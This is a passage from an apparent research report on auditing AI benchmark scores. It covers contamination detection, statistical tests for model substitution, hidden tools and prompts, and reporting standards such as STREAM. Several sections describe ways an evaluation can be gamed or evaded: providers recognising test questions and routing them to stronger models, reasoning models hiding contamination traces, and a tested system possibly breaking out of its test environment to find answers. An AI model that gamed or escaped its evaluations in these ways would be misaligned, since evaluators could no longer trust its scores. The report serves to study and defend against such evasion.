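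A model's failure to recite a test is harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on a test can leave traces long before a model can recite the test's solutions. Training a model to be an assistant also suppresses recitation, and Lau and colleagues note that a model may fail a memory quiz just because it handles the instructions badly.

Lau and colleagues developed a method that needs only one token of output at a time. They give the model the beginning of a passage from the dataset and record the next token it produces, then repeat the request with excerpts from three other items in front. The material is probably new to the model if the excerpts correct its wrong predictions. If they turn right predictions into wrong ones, they may be disrupting a memory. CoDeC uses the same idea, but this method doesn't require access to probabilities.

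Only about 10% of predictions change, so the method concentrates on places where the passage shares wording with the excerpts. It tests up to 16 places in each of 100 passages and tests each place twice, which takes at most 3,200 API calls.

On 11 open models, the method had an AUC of 95%, compared with 56–73% for three earlier methods that also use only the model's output. Here too, the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so differences between periods may have raised the AUC.

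The method worked much worse on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly didn't continue the passages. Without the excerpts, 93% of their replies were written in an assistant's voice, and the right token appeared in about 1% of the places tested. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been in the training data scored about the same as datasets from 2026. MMLU, which has been public for years, scored no higher than the 2026 datasets on any of the five models.

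Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar text so well that few of their predictions can change. If so, this type of audit will become less sensitive as models improve. The audit also requires an API feature that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers have removed that feature for newer models.

### Comparing questions from different dates

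A model can't have trained on a question that didn't exist when its training ended, so Li and Flanigan used release dates as a natural experiment. If a model does better on old questions than on new ones, it may have memorised some of the old ones. But the new questions may also be harder or cover subjects that appear less often in the training data.

A second model can help separate these explanations. Suppose model A scores 80% on the old questions and 68% on the new ones, while model B, whose training ended before either set came out, scores 60% and 51%. B can't have memorised either set, so its 9-point drop suggests the new questions are harder. That leaves only about 3 points of A's 12-point drop to explain. With 200 questions in each set, the standard error of A's drop alone is more than 4 points, so those 3 points would be weak evidence of exposure.

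The method also relies on knowing when training ended. Angulo and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify the date a company gives, and that later stages of training and retrieval can add newer material. A question published after that date may therefore still have reached the system.

### Changing the questions

Altering an old question avoids some of these problems, because the subject stays the same. Srivastava and colleagues built the test MATH() by turning problems from the MATH benchmark into small programs that choose new values, write the question and calculate the answer. One original problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. For a word of *n* letters with two E's, the answer is (*n* − 2)/*n*, or 5/7 here, so the program can generate as many new versions as needed. GPT-4 solved the original but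 only one of three new versions.

The researchers had converted 41.2% of MATH by early 2024. They reported reasoning gaps of 58% to 80%, though they used simple prompts and expected better ones to reduce the gaps.

These figures overstate the role of memory, because a model has to solve the original and all three new versions to get credit. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any version of any problem, whether or not it has seen that version before. It will solve 80% of the originals, but only about 41% (0.8⁴) of the problems in all four versions. Its reasoning gap would be 49% without any memorisation.

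New values can also make a problem harder. In one original problem, the task is to find the probability that two spinners with single-digit numbers give a two-digit even product. The program that generates new versions can use numbers of up to five digits and products of up to ten. GPT-4 solved the original and none of the new versions, but the longer multiplication may explain this as much as memorization of the original does.

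Newer models' scores have fallen less when testers changed the tasks, although the test designs differ. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, scores on altered programming tasks fell by 18% in relative terms for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 19% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those models had to solve only one altered version of each task, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 reasoning gaps.

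An unchanged score doesn't rule out exposure either. In Singh's LeakScale experiments, the models had trained on the answers, but a tester comparing their scores on the original and reworded questions would have seen almost no drop.

### An audit that adds noise to the questions

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for scores that rise when the questions get worse. In the audit, one copy of a model, the router, reads a question and passes a version of it to another copy, the worker, which sees only that version and chooses an answer. In the baseline, one router passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy condition, one to nine routers each delete information, rewrite the question and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives all their versions together.

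Song and colleagues argue that models shouldn't regularly score higher on damaged questions than on intact ones. If they do, fragments of the question may be triggering recall of memorized benchmark content. The researchers tested 12 models on 100 questions from one multiple-choice benchmark, and 10 of the 12 scored above their baseline with eight noisy routers.

There is a simpler explanation for this result. The eight routers delete different things, so the worker may be able to reconstruct the full question from their versions. It also benefits from eight readings of the question, whereas the baseline gives it only one, so a mistake by the single router can't be corrected. A fairer baseline would use eight routers that all pass on the question faithfully.

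The study does contain one equal comparison, between one noisy router and one faithful router. Across all the models, adding noise turned 112 wrong answers into right ones and 150 right answers into wrong ones. One would expect damaged questions to cause this net loss even without contamination. The audit also lacked models known to be clean, so Song and colleagues couldn't measure its false alarm rate. Its results are therefore weak evidence of contamination in any of the models tested.

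### How much exposure a test can detect

Even a well-designed test will miss contamination if too few questions are affected or the model treats them too much like unseen ones. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derived a limit from three quantities:

- α, the fraction of the benchmark's items that the model saw in training
- ρ, the separability of seen from unseen items, meaning how differently the model responds to them
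- *m*, the number of items tested

Detection depends on the product αρ√*m*. When this product is close to zero, no test can detect contamination much more often than it raises false alarms. ρ² is the average of (*r* − 1)² over responses to unseen items, where *r* is how many times as likely the response would be if the model had seen the item. If seeing an item doesn't change the model's responses, *r* is always 1 and ρ is zero.

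A particular test usually captures only part of this difference. Its efficacy, *e*, is the gap between its average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for unseen items. Efficacy can't exceed ρ.

The number of items needed follows from this definition. If the model has seen a fraction α of the benchmark, the benchmark's average score moves by α times the gap. The average of *m* scores varies by chance with a standard deviation that shrinks with √*m*, so the shift equals α*e*√*m* standard deviations. To detect exposure 80% of the time while raising false alarms only 5% of the time, the shift must be about 2.486 standard deviations (1.645 for the false alarms plus 0.841 for the detection rate). This gives the planning formula:

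*m* ≈ (2.486 / (α*e*))²

With 10% of the items exposed and an efficacy of 1, a tester needs (2.486 / 0.1)², or about 618 items. With 5% exposed and an efficacy of 0.5, the tester needs (2.486 / 0.025)², or about 9,900. Halving either the exposed share or the efficacy quadruples the number of items needed.

Many benchmarks are much smaller than that. Shihab and colleagues measured efficacy on a small open model after training it on four copies of each exposed item. The table shows the smallest exposed share that a test could reliably detect, calculated by applying the formula to these efficacies and the sizes of two well-known benchmarks. It is only a rough guide, since efficacy may differ for larger models and other kinds of question.

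| What the model trained on | Efficacy | 500 items (SWE-bench Verified) | 198 items (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 0.74 | 15% | 24% |
| The same text with the words shuffled | 0.34 | 32% | 52% |
| Answers alone | 0.15 | 74% | Not detectable even at 100% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. When the researchers repeated the experiment and compared each model with a matching unexposed model, they found no measurable trace of training on answers alone. Yet a short detail, such as a function name, can be enough for a model to pass some of the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

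Later training can make detection harder still. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, a common stage in building reasoning models, can erase much of the evidence detectors rely on while preserving most of the score gain from contamination.

The planning formula failed when Shihab and colleagues checked it on small samples. In nine experiments with well-matched seen and unseen items, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items, which should have detected exposure 80% of the time but actually did so 1% to 74% of the time. These sample sizes were typically only about 60% of what was needed. The formula assumes that average scores follow a normal distribution, which is often a poor approximation for so few items, though the researchers didn't establish that this was the cause. Simulating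 the real test in advance worked better, with detection rates of 79% to 92% in eight of the experiments, but it didn't produce a recommended sample size in the ninth.

The formula may work better for larger samples. In three experiments it predicted that 208 to 371 items would be needed, and the tests reached the target rate at 256 or 512. The researchers tried only sample sizes that doubled each time, so the true requirements could be above or below the predictions. This makes 618 and 9,900 rough estimates.

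An outside auditor can't confidently apply the formula to a closed model. Measuring the test's efficacy requires two matched sets of items, one that the model has definitely seen and one that it definitely hasn't, and the auditor generally has neither. The auditor therefore can't say how much contamination the test would have missed.

### What a positive and a negative result justify

The value of a test result depends on how often the test detects real exposure and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model saw at least a tenth of a benchmark. The table shows how the result of each of three tests should change that estimate.

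| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of exposure after a positive result | Chance of exposure after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |

An auditor learns almost nothing from a negative result on the second test. The third test could compare a benchmark with poorly matched unseen questions, and so often give false positives for exposure when the questions differ only in style.

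The most convincing evidence that a closed model has seen a test item is that it reproduces an exact detail it couldn't have guessed. If the model couldn't look the item up during the test, this justifies concluding that the item, or a close copy, was in the training data. It doesn't show how many other items the model saw or how much its score rose. Braun cites work by Magar and Schwartz showing that a model can memorise test items without using them to answer. A lower score on newer or altered questions is weaker evidence of exposure, because those questions may be harder, but it does show that the published score won't carry over to them.

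A negative result shows only that this test found no exposure. Angulo and colleagues make the general point that detection can establish that a problem exists but can't rule one out. A report of "no evidence of contamination" is informative only if it also gives the smallest exposure the test could reliably have found. Outsiders usually can't calculate that figure for closed models.

Angulo and colleagues make an exception for answers that a system finds during the test, because the evidence is in logs the evaluator already has. But the evaluator has that evidence only when the search runs in its own scaffold. If the company runs the search on its servers behind the API, the evaluator's logs may contain only the final answer.

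## Can outsiders detect hidden tools, prompts or a different model?

Outsiders can look for hidden parts of a service by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, or by setting tasks that the model alone should fail. Researchers developed the comparisons mainly to catch model substitution, which means serving a different model or version from the one named.

### Comparing two sets of answers

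A language model draws its tokens at random, so two different answers may come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers at once. Their method needs a reference model, a trusted copy whose answers serve as the standard, and it has four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the service and the reference model, several times each and with the same settings. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and collected about 10 continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long.
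2. Measure the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt. The measure that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.
3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the service's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.
4. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two new sets, and calculate the MMD again. After hundreds of repetitions, the tester knows what values chance produces.

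Suppose two answers from the reference model agree at 30% of positions on average, as do two answers from the service. If both run the same model, a reference answer and a service answer should also agree at about 30% of positions, which gives an MMD of 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If they agree at only 22%, the MMD is 0.16. If 4 of 1,000 random regroupings of the answers produce an MMD at least that high, the p-value is about 0.004, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

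In simulations, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and quantisation, which saves memory by storing the weights less precisely. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. The test caught every such swap except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the published weights. Only two of the nine companies involved had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

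Models can give different answers and still get similar benchmark scores. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much the answers differed, as measured by MMD, and how much accuracy changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports MMLU scores of 78.2% for Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for a quantised version.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each of 100 prompts, the tester also generates 100 answers with the reference model. The tester scores every answer by how high its tokens rank among the next tokens the reference model considers likely, then notes where the service's score ranks among the 100 reference scores.

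If the models are the same, the service's answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to have any rank. Over 100 prompts, about 10 of its answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 25 fall in the top tenth, the service is producing tokens that have low probability under the reference model far more often than expected by chance. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures how uneven the ranks are.

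A provider has difficulty recognising the test because each prompt is an ordinary request sent once. The test was also more sensitive than the MMD test in most of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, although neither could reliably detect the milder, 8-bit quantisation of two of the three models. The MMD test flagged one service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

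### Testing resellers of closed models

The rank test requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the maker's official API as the reference for checking companies that resell access to it.

KBF tests models on obscure numerical facts at the limit of what they can recall, where a model often repeats a wrong figure that other models don't give. Fang and colleagues have the official model propose such facts, and keep only the questions it answers consistently when they vary the prompt and settings. They then repeat these questions to measure how often the official model's answers change. A reseller fails if its answers differ from the recorded ones significantly more often than the official model's do.

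In tests on 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself. The official Claude Opus 4.6, for example, contradicted its recorded answers on 4.3% of 681 questions. One reseller's version contradicted them on 47.9%, and another's on 4.3%.

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 services on six reselling platforms. Six of the seven were supposed to be Claude models, and two were close to the threshold. Of the seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 at two prices, five failed at the lower price and one at the higher. This pattern would fit platforms substituting another model to save money, but Fang and colleagues say that a flag shows only inconsistency with the reference and that finding the cause requires other evidence.

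A reseller can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF detected this 95% of the time once the substitute handled a large enough share of requests, which ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the pair of models.

### Honest services that look guilty

A provider can change a model's answers without changing the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five small open models but left their weights unchanged, so any "different model" result was a false alarm.

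| Added system prompt | MMD test | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Overall, the MMD test wrongly accused 67% of these honest set-ups and the rank test 53%, compared with 7% for AgentProv.

AgentProv records which tool a model chooses and ignores the wording of its answers. In one task, the model must schedule a meeting using one of four calendar tools with different names but identical descriptions. A model's choices among such tools follow a stable pattern, which a short system prompt rarely changes. The tester runs each of 20 tasks 50 times and compares how often the model chose each tool. This distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 open models tested, but instructions typical of agent software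 caused false alarms for two of six models.

Because AgentProv resists the influence of system prompts, it will usually pass a service that runs the right model with a hidden prompt, even if the prompt raises the benchmark score. The MMD test is more likely to react to the prompt, but it can't distinguish a helpful prompt from a different model or a missing space.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish honest variation from partial model substitution. The method first uses the reference model to measure how surprising each answer is compared with the answers that model would normally give. Honest changes, such as a different temperature, tend to make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method finds the temperature that best fits the batch and corrects for it. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.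 The service fails if more answers exceed this threshold than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. In simulated audits of 200 requests, with 10% answered by another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. In the other three, the rates were 42%, 33% and 0%. In all three, Qwen3.6-27B replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, so an older release of the same model can be the hardest substitute to detect.

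System prompts remain a problem for this method too. One service openly adds its own system prompt, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged the service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### The missing reference for closed models

All of these tests compare a model's behavior with a reference. For an open model, the tester can use the published weights as the reference. For a closed model sold by a reseller, the tester can use the maker's official API. When the maker serves a closed model directly, outsiders have no independent reference. For example, if OpenAI attached a calculator to its official API, the reference would include the calculator, and a faithful reseller would pass the test.

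Checking token probabilities wouldn't solve this. They are very sensitive to changes in the weights, but Cai and colleagues note that a tester needs the original weights to calculate what the probabilities should be. Fang and colleagues likewise say that KBF identifies the service behind an API, not the weights alone.

Testers can still compare a closed service's answers with its own earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. An evaluator would save several hundred answers on the day of the benchmark and send the same prompts again a month later. They would also compare two batches from the same day to learn how much the service normally varies. If the answers a month later differed by more than that, something would have changed, but the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or a software fix.

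The same method can check whether the tested version of a model is the one on sale. Evaluators often test a model before its release, and they could save enough of its answers to compare with the public version's. ARC Prize could have used saved answers from the o3 preview to find out, without OpenAI's help, that the released version was different, though not why it was different.

Testers can also compare access routes, such as a company's own API and a cloud provider's. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models across the official API and OpenRouter, and all nine matched. This is good evidence that OpenRouter was passing on the same models, but it doesn't show what OpenAI runs behind either route. A mismatch between an app and an API is harder to interpret, because companies such as Anthropic openly use different system prompts for the two.

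### Questions the weights can't answer

Without a reference, a tester can look for answers that the model's weights alone shouldn't produce. The simplest approach is to turn search off and ask about events after the model's training ended. A correct answer suggests the service searched anyway or added the information to the prompt, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-5 the date.

Detecting a hidden search tool by asking about recent events requires knowing when the model's training ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates that date by asking the model about events in chronological order and finding the point where its answers get worse. Grok-4 answered well up to late 2024, which fits its developer's stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked directly for its cutoff, the model gave November 2023, a year too early.

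A model may know about events after its stated cutoff because its training data runs later than stated. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a May 2025 cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, based on DeepSeek's summary of its training data, but also cites a test by Jia that puts the effective cutoff at July 2025. A tester who relied on the stated date could mistake the model's knowledge of those two months for evidence of a hidden search engine.

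Asking about events after the model's release largely avoids this mistake, if the company hasn't updated the weights since. The facts should also be hard to guess, such as the exact score of a match. A wrong answer doesn't rule out hidden search. According to *Look It Up* (2025), models with built-in search decide when to use it, so a system with web access may still answer from memory.

Testers can invent facts that are almost impossible for a chatbot to guess. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes websites that researchers built about fictitious subjects. Each page had 10 slots, which the researchers filled with different details for each visiting program. When a chatbot later repeated a detail, they could tell which program had collected it.

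The researchers wanted to identify the programs that supply chatbots with web pages, but an auditor could adapt their method to check for hidden search. The auditor would publish an invented fact after a model's release, turn search off and ask the model about it. The smallest set of details in the study had 4,761 possible values. If all were equally likely, a model would have a 1 in 4,761 chance of guessing one such detail and about a 1 in 23 million chance of guessing two.

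A correct answer would therefore be strong evidence that the page had reached the system, but not necessarily through a search during the test. The company could have collected the page for training and quietly updated the model. A visit to the page seconds after the question would point to a live search, but the lack of a visit wouldn't rule one out, because a search engine can answer from a stored copy. Invented web pages can't reveal retrieval from a private collection, such as a company's library of solved mathematics problems.

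### Arithmetic with longer numbers

Language models make more arithmetic mistakes as numbers get longer, while a calculator handles long numbers almost as easily as short ones. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) attributes the models' decline in accuracy to the growing number of digits and carries. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked leading models to add two numbers and write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which could run a program to do the addition. Most models already made errors at 20 digits.

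A tester can look for a hidden calculator by measuring how quickly accuracy falls as the numbers being multiplied get longer. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by hand takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, its accuracy is about *p* to the power *n*². With a calculator, the model only has to copy the two numbers into the tool and copy the product out, about 4*n* digits in all. This table compares a model that answers at once and gets 99.5% of steps right, a model that reasons carefully and gets 99.99% right, and a model that uses a calculator and copies each digit correctly 99.99% of the time.

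| Digits in each number | Answers at once | Reasons carefully | Uses a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 61% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 13% | 96% | 99% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 85% | 98% |

At 10 digits, a model with a calculator is easy to distinguish from one that answers immediately, but not from one that reasons carefully. In 100 questions, the tester would expect about one mistake from careful reasoning and either none or one with the calculator. At 40 digits, the tester would expect 15 mistakes from careful reasoning and 2 with the calculator, which should be a clear difference. Real models won't match these numbers exactly, since they can check their work and may process several digits at a time.

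Hidden reasoning is the main innocent explanation for arithmetic good enough to suggest a calculator. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) measured GPT-5's accuracy on the first 15 significant digits of each answer. On multiplication, accuracy rose from 14.2% with minimal reasoning to 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Even with maximal reasoning, GPT-5 got only 34.4% of standard deviations right, although a short program can compute those too. Reasoning therefore explains these results better than a tool that the model could use for any calculation.

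Arithmetic mistakes don't prove that a system has no calculator. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations but can still get them wrong. The system may not use the tool, or may copy a number incorrectly. A hidden tool could also work only on certain types of question and leave accuracy on plain multiplication unchanged.

### Response times

Searches, extra attempts and checks all take time. When an API streams its answer, a tester can measure the wait for the first token and the gaps between tokens. *Mirage* (2026) explains that the wait mostly reflects queueing and prompt processing, while the gaps mostly reflect how fast the model generates text.

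A search before the answer should lengthen the wait for the first word. Generating several answers and choosing one should do the same, because the service can't start sending an answer until it has chosen one. A search in the middle of an answer might instead cause one unusually long pause in the output.

Many ordinary causes produce the same delays, such as a busy service or reasoning that the user can't see. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes two normal engineering techniques that change response times. Services store their processing of earlier prompts, so they respond faster to a prompt that begins the same way. Some also guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses together, which speeds up predictable text. A fixed hidden system prompt might add almost no delay, because the company could process it once and reuse the result.

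A tester could look for a hidden tool by comparing waiting times on two sets of new questions, alternating between the sets. The questions would be similar in length and difficulty, but the suspected tool would help with only one set. Suppose that waiting times have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds and the tool adds 0.3 seconds. With 100 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference in average waiting time is about 0.07 seconds, so the delay would be easy to detect. This would show that the service handled the two sets differently, but hidden reasoning could also explain the delay unless both sets required equal amounts of reasoning.

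### Billed tokens

Bills can reveal work that the answer doesn't show. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that most major companies charge for all of a model's reasoning, including the hidden parts. In its example, one API request used 2,624 reasoning tokens that the customer never saw. A high count is therefore normal for a reasoning model and doesn't indicate repeated attempts or tool calls.

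An unexpectedly low token count can be more informative. Multiplying two 40-digit numbers step by step takes about 1,600 single-digit multiplications, which should require a lot of written working. If a service repeatedly got such products right but reported only a few dozen output tokens, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it was using a calculator. Alternatively, the model might have learned an unusually efficient method, or the company might not have reported all of the model's reasoning tokens.

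Input token counts can reveal an added system prompt. Wang and colleagues sent short messages to 75 services on OpenRouter that offered open models. They compared the number of input tokens each service reported with the number they calculated from the model's published format. The counts differed for 44% of services. One version of Llama 3.2 3B had 25 extra tokens on every request, enough for a sentence or two of instructions. Other services had one extra token, and some had fewer than expected, so a mismatch can also come from a small formatting difference.

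This comparison is hard to make for a closed model, because the maker controls both the format and the count. A company could also leave its own prompt out of the bill. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns of the opposite problem, companies reporting more tokens than they used. It argues that auditors should verify whether reported tokens correspond to useful computation without seeing the full reasoning. Until auditors can do this, a token count is a company disclosure rather than an independent measurement.

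### Signs of a prompt or retrieval in the answers

A system prompt also affects what the model writes. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method by Levin and colleagues that tests whether a service uses a particular known prompt. The tester collects answers from the service and from the same model running the known prompt, then converts them into embeddings. If the average embeddings of the two sets differ by more than they would if the answers were regrouped at random, the prompts are probably different.

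If the same model is available through the API, a tester could run it with the company's published system prompt and compare its outputs with the app's to check whether the app uses that prompt. This comparison can't reveal the text of an unknown prompt. A mismatch could mean that the app uses a different prompt, but it could also come from a different temperature, the app's tools or a prompt added to the API itself.

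Prompts substantially affect a model's responses, but the effect is easy to disguise. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 288,000 responses from four families of models and found that the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation. When the underlying model was the same, their method recognised a copied prompt with an AUC of 87.6%. But on a task with short, structured answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered the AUC from 97.8% to 54.7%, little better than guessing. Many benchmarks also require short answers, which leave little style for a tester to examine.

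Retrieval may leave traces in the answers too. *RAG Collapse*, a 2026 study of search-assisted models, explains that a model can cite documents it finds by searching but can't attribute an answer from memory to a particular training document. When a model searches, its answers to factual questions should also resemble the mix of answers on the web.

Neither sign is conclusive. A model can recite a web address from its training data or invent a convincing citation, and its answers may resemble the web because it learned from the web. So *RAG Collapse* (2026) is more useful for explaining what retrieval should look like than for proving that it took place. Asking the same questions with the official search feature on and off, as *Look It Up* does, gives better evidence. If turning search off makes no difference even for very recent facts, the service may still be searching.

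### Services that recognise the test

All these methods work best when the provider treats test questions like any others. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model, and all other questions to a cheaper one. A provider can also swap in a different model for only some requests, or stop reporting token probabilities. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the MMD test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantised version of a Llama 70B model and the rest from the original.

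Testers can make their questions harder to recognise by using new ones that look like ordinary requests. Fang and colleagues can generate new questions for KBF whenever they need them. Wang and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's choice of tools. It passed on the AgentProv tasks it had practised but failed on new ones, so they recommend keeping some of the tasks private. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

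Unlike a dishonest reseller, a company that wanted a higher benchmark score would have an incentive to give recognised benchmark questions a stronger model, better tools or more attempts. An identity test based on Wikipedia text could miss this, because the company would treat the test's prompts normally.

A tester could look for such special treatment by mixing benchmark questions with new ones of the same type and difficulty, then comparing accuracy, response times and token counts. Higher accuracy on the benchmark questions could mean that the model saw them in training. Memorization would be a less likely explanation for longer response times and higher token counts on those questions, though the new questions might have been easier than intended.

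Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users is both widely applicable and reliable against a determined provider. They see more promise in attestation, a signed proof from the hardware showing which program and weights produced an answer, but the provider has to agree to supply it.

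## What disclosure and inside access can establish

Outside tests cannot reliably reveal everything behind a closed model's API, so the company has to disclose the rest in published reports or let auditors inspect it. Published reports usually omit much of what a reader needs to interpret a score. Auditors with inside access can check far more, but the public then has to trust them.

### What a report needs to state

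To work out what produced a score, a reader needs a description of the whole deployed system as it was during the test.

| What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and whether customers get the same one | The released o3 scored 23 to 47 points below the preview on ARC-AGI-1 |
| All instructions, including the company's own | OpenAI's API gave GPT-5 the date through a hidden prompt |
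| The tools, and what the system could reach on the network | Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor restricted its access |
| The number of attempts, and how the system chose among them | Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU with 32 samples each, and lost with one answer each |
| The budget of tokens, time and reasoning effort | A tenfold budget raised performance by up to 59% on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range |
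| The contamination checks, including the rule for what counts as a match | The Olmo team's filters missed about half of ZebraLogic |
| The score with the aids removed | GPT-5 lost about 17% of its accuracy on BeyondBench without tools |

OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how confirmed cases of cheating, refusal or contamination changed the score.

One run without any aids shows how much they add in total, but not how much each adds. Testing every combination of two aids, such as a search tool and a majority vote, takes four runs: with neither, with each alone, and with both. Five aids would take 32 runs. Switching off one aid at a time takes only six runs for five aids, and shows how much the finished system would lose without each of them.

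### Two reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most criteria have a minimum level and a level for full credit. At the minimum, a company must identify the model versions it tested and state whether any of them is identical to the deployed one. If none is, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in capability. A launch report for o3 that relied on the preview's scores would have needed such an estimate for full credit.

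The minimum disclosure for elicitation is a list of the methods used, covering the prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold. Full credit also requires the limits on time or tokens, settings such as temperature, and details of any fine-tuning.

STREAM also requires results under different test conditions, or a statement that no other conditions were tested. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with more scaffolding, a larger budget, and only the best of five answers counted. The last step adds 11.1 points but changes both the budget and the number of answers, so even in this example readers couldn't separate their effects.

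STREAM has no criterion for contamination, as Angulo and colleagues point out. Their own form, published in August 2026, attaches four fields to each score:

- **Strata:** the scores on different groups of items, such as common and rare diseases.
- **Elicitation budget:** the scaffold and its version, the budget, the number of attempts, and how the attempts became one score.
- **Contamination controls:** a separate entry for each of the five types.
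- **Regeneration:** whether the procedure for creating the items is public, so that others can make new ones.

The two standards work best together. Angulo and colleagues took the elicitation field from STREAM, which covers elicitation in more detail, and they leave the number of runs and statistical uncertainty to STREAM.

For each type of contamination, the tester enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" should come with a reason: nobody in the tester's position could find out, the tester didn't check, or the answer is confidential. An outsider testing a closed model will often have to enter "unknown" for direct, derivative and temporal contamination, because only the company has the training data. These entries still help readers see what to ask the company. Testers can check the other two types themselves if their logs record every search.

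Neither standard can stop a company from giving a false answer, and honest testers can overstate their controls too. In a sample record, Angulo and colleagues marked acquired contamination as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. Under a rule they wrote after their audit, the entry becomes "unknown" because nobody had monitored whether the system broke out of its test environment.

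### What published reports leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three companies' reports with STREAM, but didn't measure whether a second reader would have marked them the same way. Angulo and colleagues measured this in a larger audit. Two coders from outside their team marked 41 documents, 38 of which counted towards the results: 12 system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models), 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by outside evaluators.

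A system card can cover dozens of tests, so the coders looked only at the first capability score in each document. For full marks on elicitation, the document had to identify the scaffold and give at least two of the other details in that field. In an example from the coders' manual, a system card that describes a single attempt in a "standard internal evaluation stack" earns only partial marks, because a reader can't look up the scaffold.

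| Reported in full | System cards | Benchmark papers | Outside evaluators | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by group of items | 0% | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| Elicitation budget | 0% | 21% | 14% | 13% |
| Direct contamination | 0% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temporal contamination | 0% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Distributional contamination | 0% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Acquired contamination (21 documents where it could apply) | 0% | 0% | 14% | 5% |
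| Regeneration | 0% | 21% | 0% | 11% |

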